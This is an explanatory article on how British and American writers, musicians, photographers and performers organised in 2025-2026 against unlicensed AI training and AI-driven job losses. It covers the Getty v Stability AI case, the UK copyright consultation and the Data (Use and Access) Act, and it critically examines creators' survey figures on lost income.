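# Artists and activists organising against AI over copyright and jobs in 2026

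## Copyright, AI training and the parliamentary fight of 2024 and 2025

During 2026, writers, musicians, illustrators, photographers, performers and journalists in the United Kingdom and the United States organised against generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing works. They objected that technology companies had copied their work without permission to build these systems, and that clients and employers had begun using the systems for jobs they once paid people to do.

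In Britain, campaigners put most of their pressure on Parliament. In December 2024 the Labour government proposed letting AI companies copy published works unless the owner objected, and the campaigns of 2026 grew out of the fight over that proposal. The first stage of that fight ended in June 2025, when Parliament passed an Act that left copyright law unchanged and required ministers to report back.

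### How training copies works

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers by exposing the model to copied works. Much of the public record of how this happens comes from the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose first public version appeared in August 2022 with the backing of a British company, Stability AI.

The process began with a list compiled by LAION, a German not-for-profit organisation, which filtered a public archive of the web for images and recorded each one's address and caption. Its largest list, LAION-5B, held 5.85 billion pairs of addresses and captions but no images, so the developers had to download the image at each address to train on parts of the list. They kept these copies in Amazon's cloud storage, and the software made further, temporary copies in the processors' memory during training.

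The software then compressed each picture, added random noise to it and had the model predict the noise, using the caption as a clue. After each small batch of pictures, it adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. Each picture barely changes the weights, but training on billions of them produces a model that can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until an image matching a user's words appears. At that stage the model no longer needs the training pictures.

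Text models are trained in a similar way. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers clean the collected text, remove duplicates and split the rest into words or parts of words, which they represent as numbers. The model then repeatedly predicts the next word. A later stage, fine-tuning, repeats the process with narrower material such as case law or medical records. Training in Britain is often fine-tuning of a model that another developer built abroad. Some services, such as AI search assistants, also look up outside documents when a user asks a question, so they keep using other people's writing after training has finished.

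Whether the finished model contains copies mattered a great deal in court. Professor Brox, one of the technical experts, noted that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes once downloaded, while the weights of the early Stable Diffusion versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file. The dataset is about 64,000 times larger, so the model can't store everything it was trained on, though it could still store some of it. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical versions of particular training images, and they presumed the main cause was that those images appeared many times in the data.

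### Why creators object

In Britain, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the owner of a work control over copying it, distributing copies, performing it in public and putting it online, among other acts. Downloading a drawing to a server is copying, so the simplest complaint is that companies did this billions of times without asking or paying.

In an internal Stability chat in June 2022, two months before the model's public release, participants including the chief executive, Emad Mostaque, expected people to protest about uncompensated training once the model seemed to threaten their livelihoods. The chat included the prediction that, whatever the legal position turned out to be, "there is going to be a ton of noise over it".

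The complaint about competition is harder to fit into copyright. The UK Government accepted that generative models depend on human creativity and that their outputs may compete with the people who supplied it. But copyright protects the particular expression in a work, not ideas, facts, methods or a general style. An illustrator can therefore lose commissions to a generator that produces watercolour foxes in her style, even if it reproduces none of her paintings.

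A licence fee would address the complaint about copying but do much less about competition from AI-generated work. Getty Images, the picture agency that sued Stability, launched its own image generator with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2023 and trained it on its licensed library. Training can become a new line of business for a company with a large catalogue, but a photographer whose clients now generate their pictures loses the work whether or not the developer paid for the training data. Although their interests were never identical, catalogue owners and individual creators could back the same demand in 2025 because both opposed unlicensed training.

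Developers reply that training extracts statistical patterns, which nobody owns. The experts in the Getty case described most of what ends up in a model's weights in roughly the same way. But this reply is a weaker answer to the complaint about the copies developers make in order to train the model.

### What British law allows

Copying a protected work generally requires the owner's permission, but two exceptions in the 1988 Act are relevant to AI training. Section 28A covers certain temporary copies. Section 29A, Britain's only text and data mining exception, lets people copy protected works without permission for computer analysis in non-commercial research. Parliament has never passed a commercial equivalent.

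A company training a commercial model in Britain without licences would probably have to rely on the exception for temporary copies. Stable Diffusion's developers kept whole datasets in cloud storage. Those copies seem hard to describe as temporary, though no court had to decide the point in the Getty case.

The research exception in section 29A also has an unclear boundary, because non-commercial research can easily feed a commercial product. Stable Diffusion, for example, grew out of academic work at universities in Munich and Heidelberg. A not-for-profit compiled the data, and Stability supplied the computing power. All of this took place outside British copyright law, so section 29A did not apply.

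The larger gap is geographical, because the law that applies is normally that of the country where the copying happens. The European Union has a general data mining exception from which owners can withdraw their works, and Japan and Singapore have their own exceptions. American developers rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. American courts apply it case by case and are still divided over AI. Developers can choose where to train, and the UK Government observed that they often do so in the countries with the most flexible rules. British law was therefore strict as written but had little effect on the models that British people used.

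### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty sued Stability in January 2023, alleging that the company had scraped millions of pictures from Getty's websites and trained on them without consent. Stability admitted that at least some Getty images were used in training, and that one of the LAION lists held about 12.3 million items from Getty's sites. Some generated pictures contained versions of Getty's watermark.

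But the claim about training depended on the copying having happened in Britain. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of this and dropped the claim. It also dropped a claim about infringing outputs, because Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced them.

That left secondary infringement, which covers dealing in copies that somebody else may have made. The 1988 Act forbids people from importing or distributing an "infringing copy" if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because people in Britain had downloaded its weights, perhaps millions of times, and making those weights in Britain would have required copying Getty's pictures. Getty's barrister stressed the need to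 stop people from doing the copying abroad and importing the results.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025. She agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights qualifies. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy for the short time that it held Sony's work. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained any of Getty's works. She said the copying during development was "of no relevance" to whether the weights were an infringing copy. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about watermarks in the output of older versions.

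The reasoning leaves some room for claimants who can show that a model memorised their work. Getty did not argue that the weights contained any of its pictures, and the judge found no evidence that the model had memorised one. The judge also found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that its training data included copyright works scraped without consent, so the company could not have relied on ignorance as a defence if she had accepted Getty's reading of "infringing copy".

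In another finding unfavourable to creators, the judge held that using Stable Diffusion through a website that runs on foreign servers imports nothing, because no copy of the model reaches the user. On that view, Getty's argument could apply only to models that people download. Even if Getty won, the argument would not cover companies that keep their models on servers abroad and sell access to them, as many of the largest AI companies do.

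Getty got permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. The same judge said in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that reasonable lawyers may differ on the meaning of "infringing copy", and that no court had considered the point for an AI model. Tobitt (2025), in the trade title Press Gazette, summarised Getty's position as arguing that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. The judge also formally dismissed the claims Getty had dropped. She had the order record that Getty pursued them as far as closing submissions and then abandoned them, because she wanted nobody to suggest later that a court had ruled on them.

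The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* in the week set for the hearing. The High Court's reading stands unless a higher court disagrees. The appeal concerns only imported models, so this litigation can no longer settle whether a company needs a licence to train models commercially in Britain.

### The four options, and one illustrator

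Governments had been trying to settle that question through legislation since before ChatGPT. After a consultation in 2021, the Conservative government decided on a copyright exception for any commercial purpose that owners could not opt out of, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). It backed down in 2023 after the creative industries protested. Labour held its own consultation from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, with four options numbered 0 to 3.

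Suppose an illustrator in Leeds has 300 drawings on her own website. Publishers and bookshops show some of them on their pages, and admirers have reposted others on social media.

Option 0 was to leave the law unchanged. An artist would keep her right to refuse, and a company that copied her portfolio in Britain to train a commercial model would generally need her permission. If the company copied it in Virginia, she would have to rely on American law. She would also have to find out about the copying. Getty had a watermark, a public dataset and the money for what the judge called "vast expense", and it still could not prove its training claim.

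Option 1 was to strengthen copyright so that developers needed a licence in all cases. Under this opt-in system, companies could train on a work only if its owner had agreed. The illustrator would have a clear right to refuse or to name a price. But no developer will negotiate separately with the owners of billions of images, so any income would most likely come through collective licensing, in which one body licenses many owners' works together and distributes the fees. Her share for 300 drawings might be very small. The rule would also need to cover models trained overseas, as some respondents urged, or developers could avoid it by training elsewhere.

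Option 2 was a broad data mining exception. It would let any company copy any work it could lawfully access, including all 300 drawings, for commercial training without paying. She could protect the drawings only by taking them off the open web, where clients find her.

Option 3, the government's preferred option, was the same kind of exception with an opt-out, meaning that companies could use works for training unless the owner objected. Developers would also have had to meet some transparency requirements. The illustrator could opt out by placing a machine-readable notice on her website, but it would not cover copies on the bookshop's page or on social media. LAION's lists record web addresses, so the same drawing at a second address is a separate entry. A notice posted in 2026 would also not remove a drawing from a model that a company trained in 2024.

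There was still a serious case for option 3. If a strict law drives training abroad, the illustrator cannot use her right to refuse. A looser law that brought training to Britain would give her refusal some legal force, and the transparency rules would help her check whether anyone had respected it. This argument depends on developers moving training to Britain. Some respondents from the AI and research sectors told the government that option 3 was more restrictive than the rules in other countries and so would not make Britain competitive. If they were right, creators would have given up a general right to refuse, and very little training would have come under British law.

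Campaigners also distrusted the consultation itself. The fourth question in the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* asked whether respondents agreed that option 3 was "most likely to meet the objectives", before the fifth asked which option they preferred. The Freelance's *Keeping the fruits of copyright*, from the London freelance branch of the National Union of Journalists, said the consultation was slanted towards an exception that would suit Google.

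The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Most came from the creative sector and most rejected option 3, although many repeated or built on template letters that campaign groups had circulated. The total is better evidence of how well creators had organised than of public opinion.

### The organisations

Several bodies recur in the British campaigns from this point on:

- The Creators' Rights Alliance brings together unions and associations of individual creators, from authors to photographers, to lobby as one.
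- The Society of Authors is a trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators.
- The Musicians' Union represents working musicians.
- Equity is the union for actors and other performers.
- The National Union of Journalists represents journalists, including many freelances.
- The Association of Illustrators and the Association of Photographers speak for their professions.
- The Creative Rights in AI Coalition joins creators' groups with publishers, record companies and other businesses that own rights.
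- The News Media Association is the trade body of the newspaper publishers.

The Creative Rights in AI Coalition brought together catalogue owners and individual creators. The newspapers also gave the campaign control of the front pages, which few protest movements have.

### The protests of February 2025

The campaign peaked on 25 February, the day the consultation closed, when Kate Bush, Annie Lennox, Damon Albarn and more than a thousand other musicians put their names to *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. The twelve track titles, read in order, formed a demand that the British government not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies. The organiser, the composer Ed Newton-Rex, had run the audio team at Stability AI until he resigned in late 2023 over the company's view that training on copyright works was fair use.

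That morning the major newspapers ran identical covers protesting against the exception under the slogan "Make It Fair". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. lawmakers back artists' protest against government plans*, reported that the House of Commons culture and technology committees joined in a day later, urging the government not to introduce the exception for now. Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the culture committee, argued that an opt-out made no sense while the technology to enforce it did not exist, and called for much tougher rules on disclosing training data. Google and OpenAI had declined to give evidence to the committees, saying the consultation was still open, which the chairs called disappointing.

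Campaigners also circulated open letters. In October 2024 Newton-Rex published a one-sentence statement calling unlicensed training a major and unjust threat to livelihoods, and it gathered more than ten thousand signatures within days. In May 2025 over 400 well-known people and organisations, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, sent the prime minister, Keir Starmer, a more tactical letter. It asked the government to accept a single amendment to a bill, just before the House of Lords voted on it.

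The signatories' fame drew attention to the campaign, but it also gave ministers an easy reply, because few voters worry about Elton John's income. The people with the most to lose were session players and freelance illustrators. Meyer cited a report in *The Guardian* that ministers might make concessions for certain sectors. Officially, the government promised only to make no decision until it had a practical plan.

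### Baroness Kidron's amendments

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, wrote the amendment mentioned in the May letter. The government had no copyright bill before Parliament, so she used the nearest available, the Data (Use and Access) Bill. It dealt with matters such as sharing customer data and digital identity checks, and ministers had not intended it to cover copyright.

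Kidron wanted input transparency, which would require AI developers to disclose the works they use to train their models, because owners can't charge for or sue over a use they don't know about. The amendments that the Lords first passed, by 145 votes to 126 in January 2025, would also have applied British copyright law to AI services with links to the United Kingdom, wherever the training took place. The narrower version she pressed in May required ministers to make regulations under which developers would disclose the copyright works they had used.

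This narrower version would not have rescued Getty's claim over training. Stable Diffusion was unusually open, and anyone could inspect its training list, so Getty already had most of the information that disclosure rules would have supplied. It lost that claim because it could not show that the copying took place in Britain. Disclosure would have helped more in licence negotiations and foreign courts, and it would have mattered most to people like the Leeds illustrator, whose work has no watermark to reveal the copying. The January version, which also covered training abroad, came closer to addressing the real weakness in British law.

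The government accepted the principle of transparency but rejected the amendments. Ministers argued that a data bill was the wrong place for such rules, that they should deal with disclosure, licensing and exceptions together, and that acting now would prejudge the consultation. Campaigners answered that the government had already prejudged it by naming a preferred option, and that delay would let AI companies continue copying work without paying.

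A bill becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text. When they differ, it passes back and forth between them, a stage called ping-pong. The Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed Kidron's January clauses. On 12 May the Lords voted for her new version by 272 to 125. Two days later the Commons removed it by 297 to 168, and the government invoked financial privilege, the rule that the elected House controls public spending, arguing that regulation would cost money. Kidron reworded the amendment to get round this, and on 19 May the Lords backed her again by 287 to 118. The Commons rejected that version and another that the Lords passed on 2 June by 242 to 116.

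The Lords gave way on 11 June, as by convention they eventually do. The Freelance wrote that the amendments had always been meant as a template for a future bill. That may have been true of part of the campaign, but it reads a little like consolation, because peers rarely defy the Commons so many times over wording they expect to lose.

### Sections 135 and 136

The campaign got two reporting duties into the bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 on 19 June. Section 135 required the government to publish an assessment of the economic impact of the four options. Section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI systems, covering developers' access to data, transparency, technical tools for controlling access, licensing and enforcement. Ministers had nine months to publish both.

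Neither section required developers to disclose anything or pay anyone, and neither changed what counts as infringement. A day after the Act became law, Getty referred in a letter to its decision to abandon the training claim. The creators' best-funded challenge in the British courts had therefore also narrowed sharply within about a week of the Lords giving way.

The duties still had some value. The government had opened the consultation with a preferred option, and now had to publish the economic case for it alongside the case for the other three by a fixed date. The Freelance also understood that ministers had committed not to legislate before the reports came out. That removed the immediate danger of an exception and gave campaigners until March 2026, when the government would drop its preference for the opt-out, to collect evidence of how AI was affecting their members' work. The newsletter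 told readers to expect the fight over a bill in late 2026 and 2027.

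## January 2026: British creators report lost work and income

On 29 January 2026, with the government's two reports due in March, five creators' organisations launched their own, *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of GenAI*, and gathered with their members in Granary Square, in London's technology district at King's Cross. The five were the Society of Authors, Equity, the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers and the Independent Society of Musicians, all members of the Creators' Rights Alliance. They represent more than 80,000 creators, according to the press release, Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026). No publisher, record company or newspaper group helped write the report.

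Isabelle Doran, who runs the Association of Photographers, explained the timing to a meeting of freelance journalists in February. She and her colleagues knew the government's assessment was coming and doubted that ministers would "paint the right picture" of what was happening to creators' jobs, according to London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity*. Publishing first meant they could give MPs their own figures to compare with the official ones. The branch told its readers to send their MP a copy before 18 March, when the government's report was due.

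In the foreword, Baroness Kidron accused the government of "presiding over one of the greatest acts of theft in modern history". A government spokesperson replied that ministers were still talking to creatives and looking for a solution that would let them thrive.

### The CLEAR framework

The organisations arranged their demands under the acronym CLEAR, and the law firm Wiggin summarised each one in *AI and Copyright*.

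The C stands for "consent first", an opt-in system. According to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, creators could also choose which of their works to include. The illustrator in Leeds could license old sketches and withhold the characters her publishers pay for.

L stands for "licensing, not scraping". The organisations wanted each sector to have its own licensing model, developed with its unions and representative bodies. They also suggested that the law might have to set minimum standards for transparency, consent and pay, because powerful intermediaries could otherwise sign secret deals with AI companies and keep most of the money. This complaint is as much about companies that control large catalogues as about AI companies, which helps explain why the creators' bodies wanted their own document.

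In *All 2.4 million of Britain's creative workers are at risk*, the columnist Richard Morrison (2026) described this second demand as a statutory licensing scheme covering all AI companies. If he meant a compulsory licence, under which a developer pays a set fee and the owner cannot refuse, the scheme would contradict the first demand. Wiggin's version, in which the law sets minimum terms for negotiated licences, fits the rest of the framework better.

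The third demand, "ethical use of training data", would require developers to build their datasets from lawfully licensed works, which adds little to the first two demands.

Under "accountability and transparency", developers would have to disclose their training data and give creators a simple tool for checking whether their work is in it. This resembles what Kidron had tried to add to the data bill. The organisations went further by asking developers to explain whether an output relies on an identifiable style, voice or performer. Developers would usually struggle to do this, because each work in a training set barely changes the finished model. It is easier when the user names the artist. Chris Haughton, a children's author and illustrator, asked the image generator Midjourney for a squirrel in the style of Chris Haughton, and it produced one. The cover of his book *A Bit Lost* appeared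 88 times in one dataset, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*.

The last letter covers "remuneration and rights". Besides payment for training, the organisations asked for a personality right to protect a person's "name, likeness, performance and distinctive creative identity", as quoted in The Stage's *On the brink*. Equity's members probably need this right more than anyone else in the group, because a studio can record an actor's face or voice once and reuse the digital replica indefinitely, and copyright doesn't give actors ownership of their face or voice. The Scottish actor Briony Monroe believes that the makers of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated performer unveiled in 2025, used her likeness, and she is pursuing a case.

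The phrase "distinctive creative identity" matters most to illustrators and photographers. Copyright does not protect style, so this is the one part of CLEAR that might help an artist whose clients generate imitations of her work. It is also the part most likely to cause disputes among artists, who have always learned by imitating one another. A right broad enough to stop a generator from producing a squirrel in Haughton's style might also apply to a student who paints one.

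Some of the people the framework was meant to help did not want to sell licences. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 89.9 per cent of respondents to the Association of Photographers' January 2026 survey said they had no interest in licensing their pictures for machine learning. Doran said her members saw no reason to license to companies that had already taken their pictures without paying, though some might consider it once they had been compensated. Until then, developers could license photographs lawfully under the CLEAR rules, but few photographers would agree to it.

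Morrison sympathised with the demands but doubted that a British government acting alone could impose them on American companies. He preferred taxing the companies, or the phones and laptops people use to access their products, and giving the money to the creative industries.

### What each profession reported

Rachel Drury, a researcher who had recently completed a doctorate on computational creativity, wrote the report. According to The Stage, she drew on surveys that the five organisations ran between 2023 and 2025. The surveys covered about 10,000 creators in total.

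The oldest figures traceable to a particular survey are for literary translators and for the illustrators in the Society of Authors. The society surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors throughout January 2024 and received 787 responses. Among respondents, 36 per cent of translators and 26 per cent of illustrators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, while 43 per cent of translators and 37 per cent of illustrators said the income from their work had "decreased in value" because of it. The society's announcement, reposted as Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing*, does not give the number of translators or illustrators who responded, but each group must have been much smaller than 787. Drury used the same four percentages two years later.

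Publishers Weekly reported much worse results for authors as a whole: 86 per cent said AI had already reduced their earnings, 72 per cent said it had cut their job opportunities, and 57 per cent said their career was no longer sustainable. The 2024 announcement gave two of the same percentages for different findings. It said 86 per cent of respondents worried that AI would mimic their style or devalue human work, and 57 per cent of non-fiction writers expected it to harm their future income. The match may be a coincidence, since the 2024 results contain nothing like the 72 per cent. Still, Publishers Weekly gave neither a date nor a sample for its figures, and the 86 per cent can't be relied on without seeing the question that produced it.

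Nearly a third of illustrators said they had lost commissions or had projects cancelled, according to The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*. More than half of authors and 58 per cent of photographers reported similar losses.

The figure for musicians measures concern about future earnings rather than income already lost. In the Independent Society of Musicians' survey, 73 per cent said they believed unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living, as Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026) reported. Within weeks, Lacy and Collett (2026) reported it as lost income in *(Still) Waiting for Clear Paths Forward*, writing that almost three quarters of musicians had seen AI reduce their income by several thousand pounds. Some musicians did describe cuts of up to 50 per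 cent, but that was the worst case.

PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, published a survey of more than 2,600 members in the same week. It found that 76 per cent thought AI could harm their livelihoods, 7 per cent more than in a similar survey in 2023. The two bodies got similar answers to similar questions, which is reasonable evidence that most British musicians who answer such surveys are worried, but neither result measures how much work they have lost.

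### Who said their work had been scraped

The most quoted finding from the launch was that 99 per cent of creators said AI companies had scraped their work without consent. The Independent reported this as a share of creatives in general, while Wiggin reported it as a share of the roughly 10,000 people surveyed.

Doran, the association's chief executive and one of the people behind the report, described it differently when she presented the photographers' figures at a meeting in the Commons in June. According to London Freelance Branch's *'No means no'*, she said a survey by her association had found that 99 per cent of members had had their work scraped.

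Other surveys also make it doubtful that the 99 per cent figure covers everybody. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for writers when others copy their work, had earlier surveyed 13,574 people, and 77 per cent of the authors did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. That society's report was also called *A Brave New World?* In a later study of British novelists, 59 per cent said they knew that developers had trained AI on their books. The Society of Authors' announcement of its January 2024 survey included no result on the question, so its 787 respondents can hardly have contributed to the 99 per cent figure.

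The figure most likely covers only photographers, and it reflects what they believe. Datasets such as LAION-5B are so large that a photographer with thousands of pictures on the open web is probably right to assume a scraper has copied some of them, but few respondents could have checked every model.

### What surveys of members can show

The combined surveys of 10,000 people are not equivalent to a single survey of that size, because the organisations asked different professions different questions over about three years, while the technology was changing quickly. A translator who answered in January 2024 was describing a market that had largely changed by the launch.

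The surveys do show that some clients have replaced paid work with AI-generated material. Doran said that some photographers pitching for commissions now have to compete against an AI proposal. The report's case studies included commercial photographers who lost large contracts and an illustrator who saw AI replicate a style he had developed for a client.

How common this is remains much less certain, because people choose whether to answer a survey about AI. The musicians' society advertised a two-minute AI survey in The Unsigned Guide, open to anyone in the industry. Musicians who had lost work had more reason to respond than those who had noticed no effect.

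About 600 of the association's 3,000 members responded to the photographers' survey of January 2026, and 58 per cent of them, roughly 348 people, had lost commissions to generative AI. The share among all members could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the other 2,400 had lost any, to 92 per cent, if all of them had. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but the survey alone isn't enough to determine it. It may also have missed some losses, because photographers who have given up the trade have probably stopped paying the membership fee.

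Respondents also have to guess why they lost work. A magazine that stops commissioning drawings rarely tells the illustrator whether it started using an image generator or ran out of money.

None of this supports The Independent's report that one in three creative jobs was at risk, or Morrison's claim that AI had already destroyed a third of them. A third of the 2.4 million jobs in Britain's creative industries is 800,000, and losses on that scale would be obvious in the national employment figures. The official definition of those industries also includes software, and none of the five organisations represents software workers. "At risk" is more plausible, but a survey of members can't support that forecast either.

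### The photographers' estimate

By January 2026, the Association of Photographers had surveyed its members three times about work lost to generative AI. In September 2024, 30 per cent had lost commissions to it. Early in 2025 the share was 58 per cent and the average loss was £14,400, according to 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*. In the January 2026 survey the share was still 58 per cent, but the average loss had risen by 142 per cent to £34,900. Drury's report used the earlier figures, although the association had updated the average loss two days before the report's launch.

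The share of photographers losing work nearly doubled in about five months, then did not change for a year, even though image generators kept improving. Perhaps the most exposed photographers had all lost some work by early 2025 and went on to lose more. A change in who chose to answer could also produce this pattern.

Doran multiplied the average by the association's 3,000 members and got about £104 million a year. She then multiplied it by the 50,000 professional photographers thought to work in the United Kingdom and got £1.745 billion. She gave the second figure for "perspective", and acknowledged that many photographers are employees in fashion or online retail who may not be in the same position.

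Both totals assume that everyone loses the average amount. Yet 42 per cent of respondents reported no lost commissions, and Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* described the £34,900 as the loss among the 58 per cent who did. If only those people bear it, the association's total falls to about £61 million and the national one to £1.012 billion. PetaPixel gave the latter figure, as £1,012 million, for the loss of the association's members and converted it to 1.4 million dollars. It seems that somebody had corrected the national total for the 58 per cent and that the result was then mislabelled as the association's.

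The national total needs a second correction because the association's members run unusually large businesses. Doran put their average turnover at £117,000, against a median of about £38,000 for photographers in general. A loss of £34,900 is about 30 per cent of the members' average turnover but nearly all of the general median. If photographers lose the same share of turnover whatever the size of their business, the typical loss is about £11,300.

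| Who bears the loss | Number of people | Loss each | Total a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the survey respondents who lost work | 348 | £34,900 | £12 million |
| 58% of the association's members | 1,740 | £34,900 | £61 million |
| All of the association's members | 3,000 | £34,900 | £105 million |
| 58% of UK photographers, scaled to median turnover | 29,000 | £11,300 | £330 million |
| All UK photographers, scaled to median turnover | 50,000 | £11,300 | £570 million |
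| 58% of UK photographers | 29,000 | £34,900 | £1.01 billion |
| All UK photographers | 50,000 | £34,900 | £1.745 billion |

With both corrections, the national loss comes to around £330 million, less than a fifth of Doran's figure but still a very large amount for a profession of this size. This estimate is rough. Multiplying a median by a headcount tends to understate a total, because a few big earners pull the mean above the median. But the calculation could also overstate the loss, since it still assumes that a school portrait photographer is as likely to lose work as the association's members, most of whom work in advertising, design and editorial.

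London Freelance Branch also reported a higher estimate from Doran of £1.88 billion, which took the median turnover into account. But the median turnover of £38,000 multiplied by 50,000 photographers is £1.9 billion, so the higher estimate is close to British photographers' total annual turnover. They can't have lost that much to AI unless nearly all of them stopped working. A turnover figure seems to have been mistaken for a loss somewhere between the calculation and the write-up. Even the lower estimate of £1.745 billion would be nearly three quarters of the whole British photography industry's value, which the association puts at £2.4 billion.

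The average reported loss had risen by 142 per cent, but the association's press release on the survey said that income was "down by 142%", which is impossible for a photographer's turnover. PetaPixel reported that respondents' income had gone up by 10 per cent in a year. Reported losses and income can both rise if photographers found other work, or if they measured the loss against what they would otherwise have earned. A reader who sees only the £34,900 figure will wrongly imagine that respondents were, on average, much poorer than the year before.

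The association also reported that members were licensing 65 per cent fewer commissioned images. The average per person fell by 54 per cent, from 10,500 images in 2025 to 4,800 in 2026. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* also gave the totals, about 1.8 million and 628,000 images, which do show a 65 per cent fall. Dividing each total by its average suggests that about 170 people answered the question in 2025 and only about 130 in 2026, so part of the reported fall comes from having fewer respondents. If a similarly small group reported the financial losses, a few photographers with very large losses could have raised the average considerably. One respondent reported losing between £50,000 and £100,000.

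Doran called the losses a "value transfer" from photographers to generative AI, but AI companies receive only a small part of the money. A client who replaces a £5,000 shoot with a cheap subscription keeps nearly all of the £5,000. Photographers' lost turnover also overstates their lost profit, because they avoid some costs when a shoot doesn't happen. These costs can be considerable. Tim Flach, the association's president, pays about £10,000 to bring a tiger into a studio setting.

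### Novelists, freelance writers and illustrators

Academic researchers, who have less at stake in the answers, have asked similar questions. In 2025 Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 people in the book trade, such as commissioning editors and literary agents. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reported that 39 per cent of the novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 per cent expected it to in future. Just over half thought it was likely to replace their work entirely.

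The 39 per cent is less than half the 86 per cent that Publishers Weekly gave for authors in *Brave New World?*. The groups differ, since novelists do not depend on the routine copywriting that AI took over first. But many rely on other jobs to pay for their novels, and some of the losses in Collett's study came from that work. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), which published the study with Cambridge, also mentioned competition from AI-generated books and imitations sold under real authors' names. The imitations are closer to fraud than to automation, and enforcement against online booksellers might help sooner than copyright reform would.

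Collett's study also surveys what people believe has happened to them, and its 39 per cent figure represents only about 100 of 258 novelists. Even with a random sample, chance could shift the result by six percentage points either way. The study's advantage is that its sample, date and question are all documented. Queen Mary University of London had also surveyed British creative workers with the Institute for the Future of Work and others, and reported in *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI* that the workers feared for their jobs and wanted tighter regulation.

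Surveys that cover gains as well as losses usually find some gains. In a writers' survey in the summer of 2025, nearly half of the freelancers said AI had reduced demand for their work, but 21 per cent of the most advanced AI users said demand had risen, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025). Writers with plenty of clients may simply have more reason to use AI, so the result doesn't show that writers would benefit from learning the tools.

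The most positive figures come from Moises, a company that makes AI tools for musicians. Among 983 people who earn money from music, 26 per cent said AI had increased their income, fewer than 4 per cent said it had reduced it, and 56 per cent reported no change. Moises has as much interest in this result as a campaign group has in the opposite one. The surveys on each side also covered different technology. The most common use among the AI users in the Moises survey, at 71 per cent, was separating a recording into its individual instruments and voices. Only 24 per cent generated whole songs, which is the use that British composers fear. A guitarist can easily benefit from separating recordings and still lose work to generated songs.

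Job counts don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, but they don't show why jobs were lost. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs fell by over 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University. Those years include the long Hollywood strikes of 2023 as well as the spread of generative AI. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to compare work that AI can do with similar work that it can't, before and after the tools arrived. None of the British organisations' surveys was designed to do this.

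The most recent British figures are from the Association of Illustrators. In November 2026, Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reported that almost half of the more than 500 illustrators surveyed had lost work to generative AI, compared with nearly a third in *Brave New World?*. The association's *AI and the Future of Illustration*, which appears to be the survey invitation, mentioned reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation before the first question, which may have influenced some answers. The association was more careful about causes than some of the January coverage. According to the Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *AI冲击插画行业 英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), the association also blamed the weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets in its report.

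## January to June 2026: American artists campaign against unlicensed training

On 22 January 2026, a week before British creators launched *Brave New World?*, hundreds of American artists and performers began a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation". They posted matching banners of visual static on social media, and newspapers carried full-page advertisements with the same message. The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, told its members they might also see the message at their local bus station. The static represented a future "bland and devoid of human creativity", according to *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026) in Allegro, the magazine of a musicians' union branch.

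While the British organisations had built their case on surveys of lost work, the American statement was mainly about copying. It accused some of the biggest technology companies of building AI platforms from creators' work without permission, which it called "theft, plain and simple", as quoted in Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026).

The signatories included the actors Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, the band R.E.M. and the novelists Jodi Picoult and Jonathan Franzen. PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* reported more than 700 signatories, and IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* reported nearly 800. The organisers invited others to sign, so the list was probably still growing.

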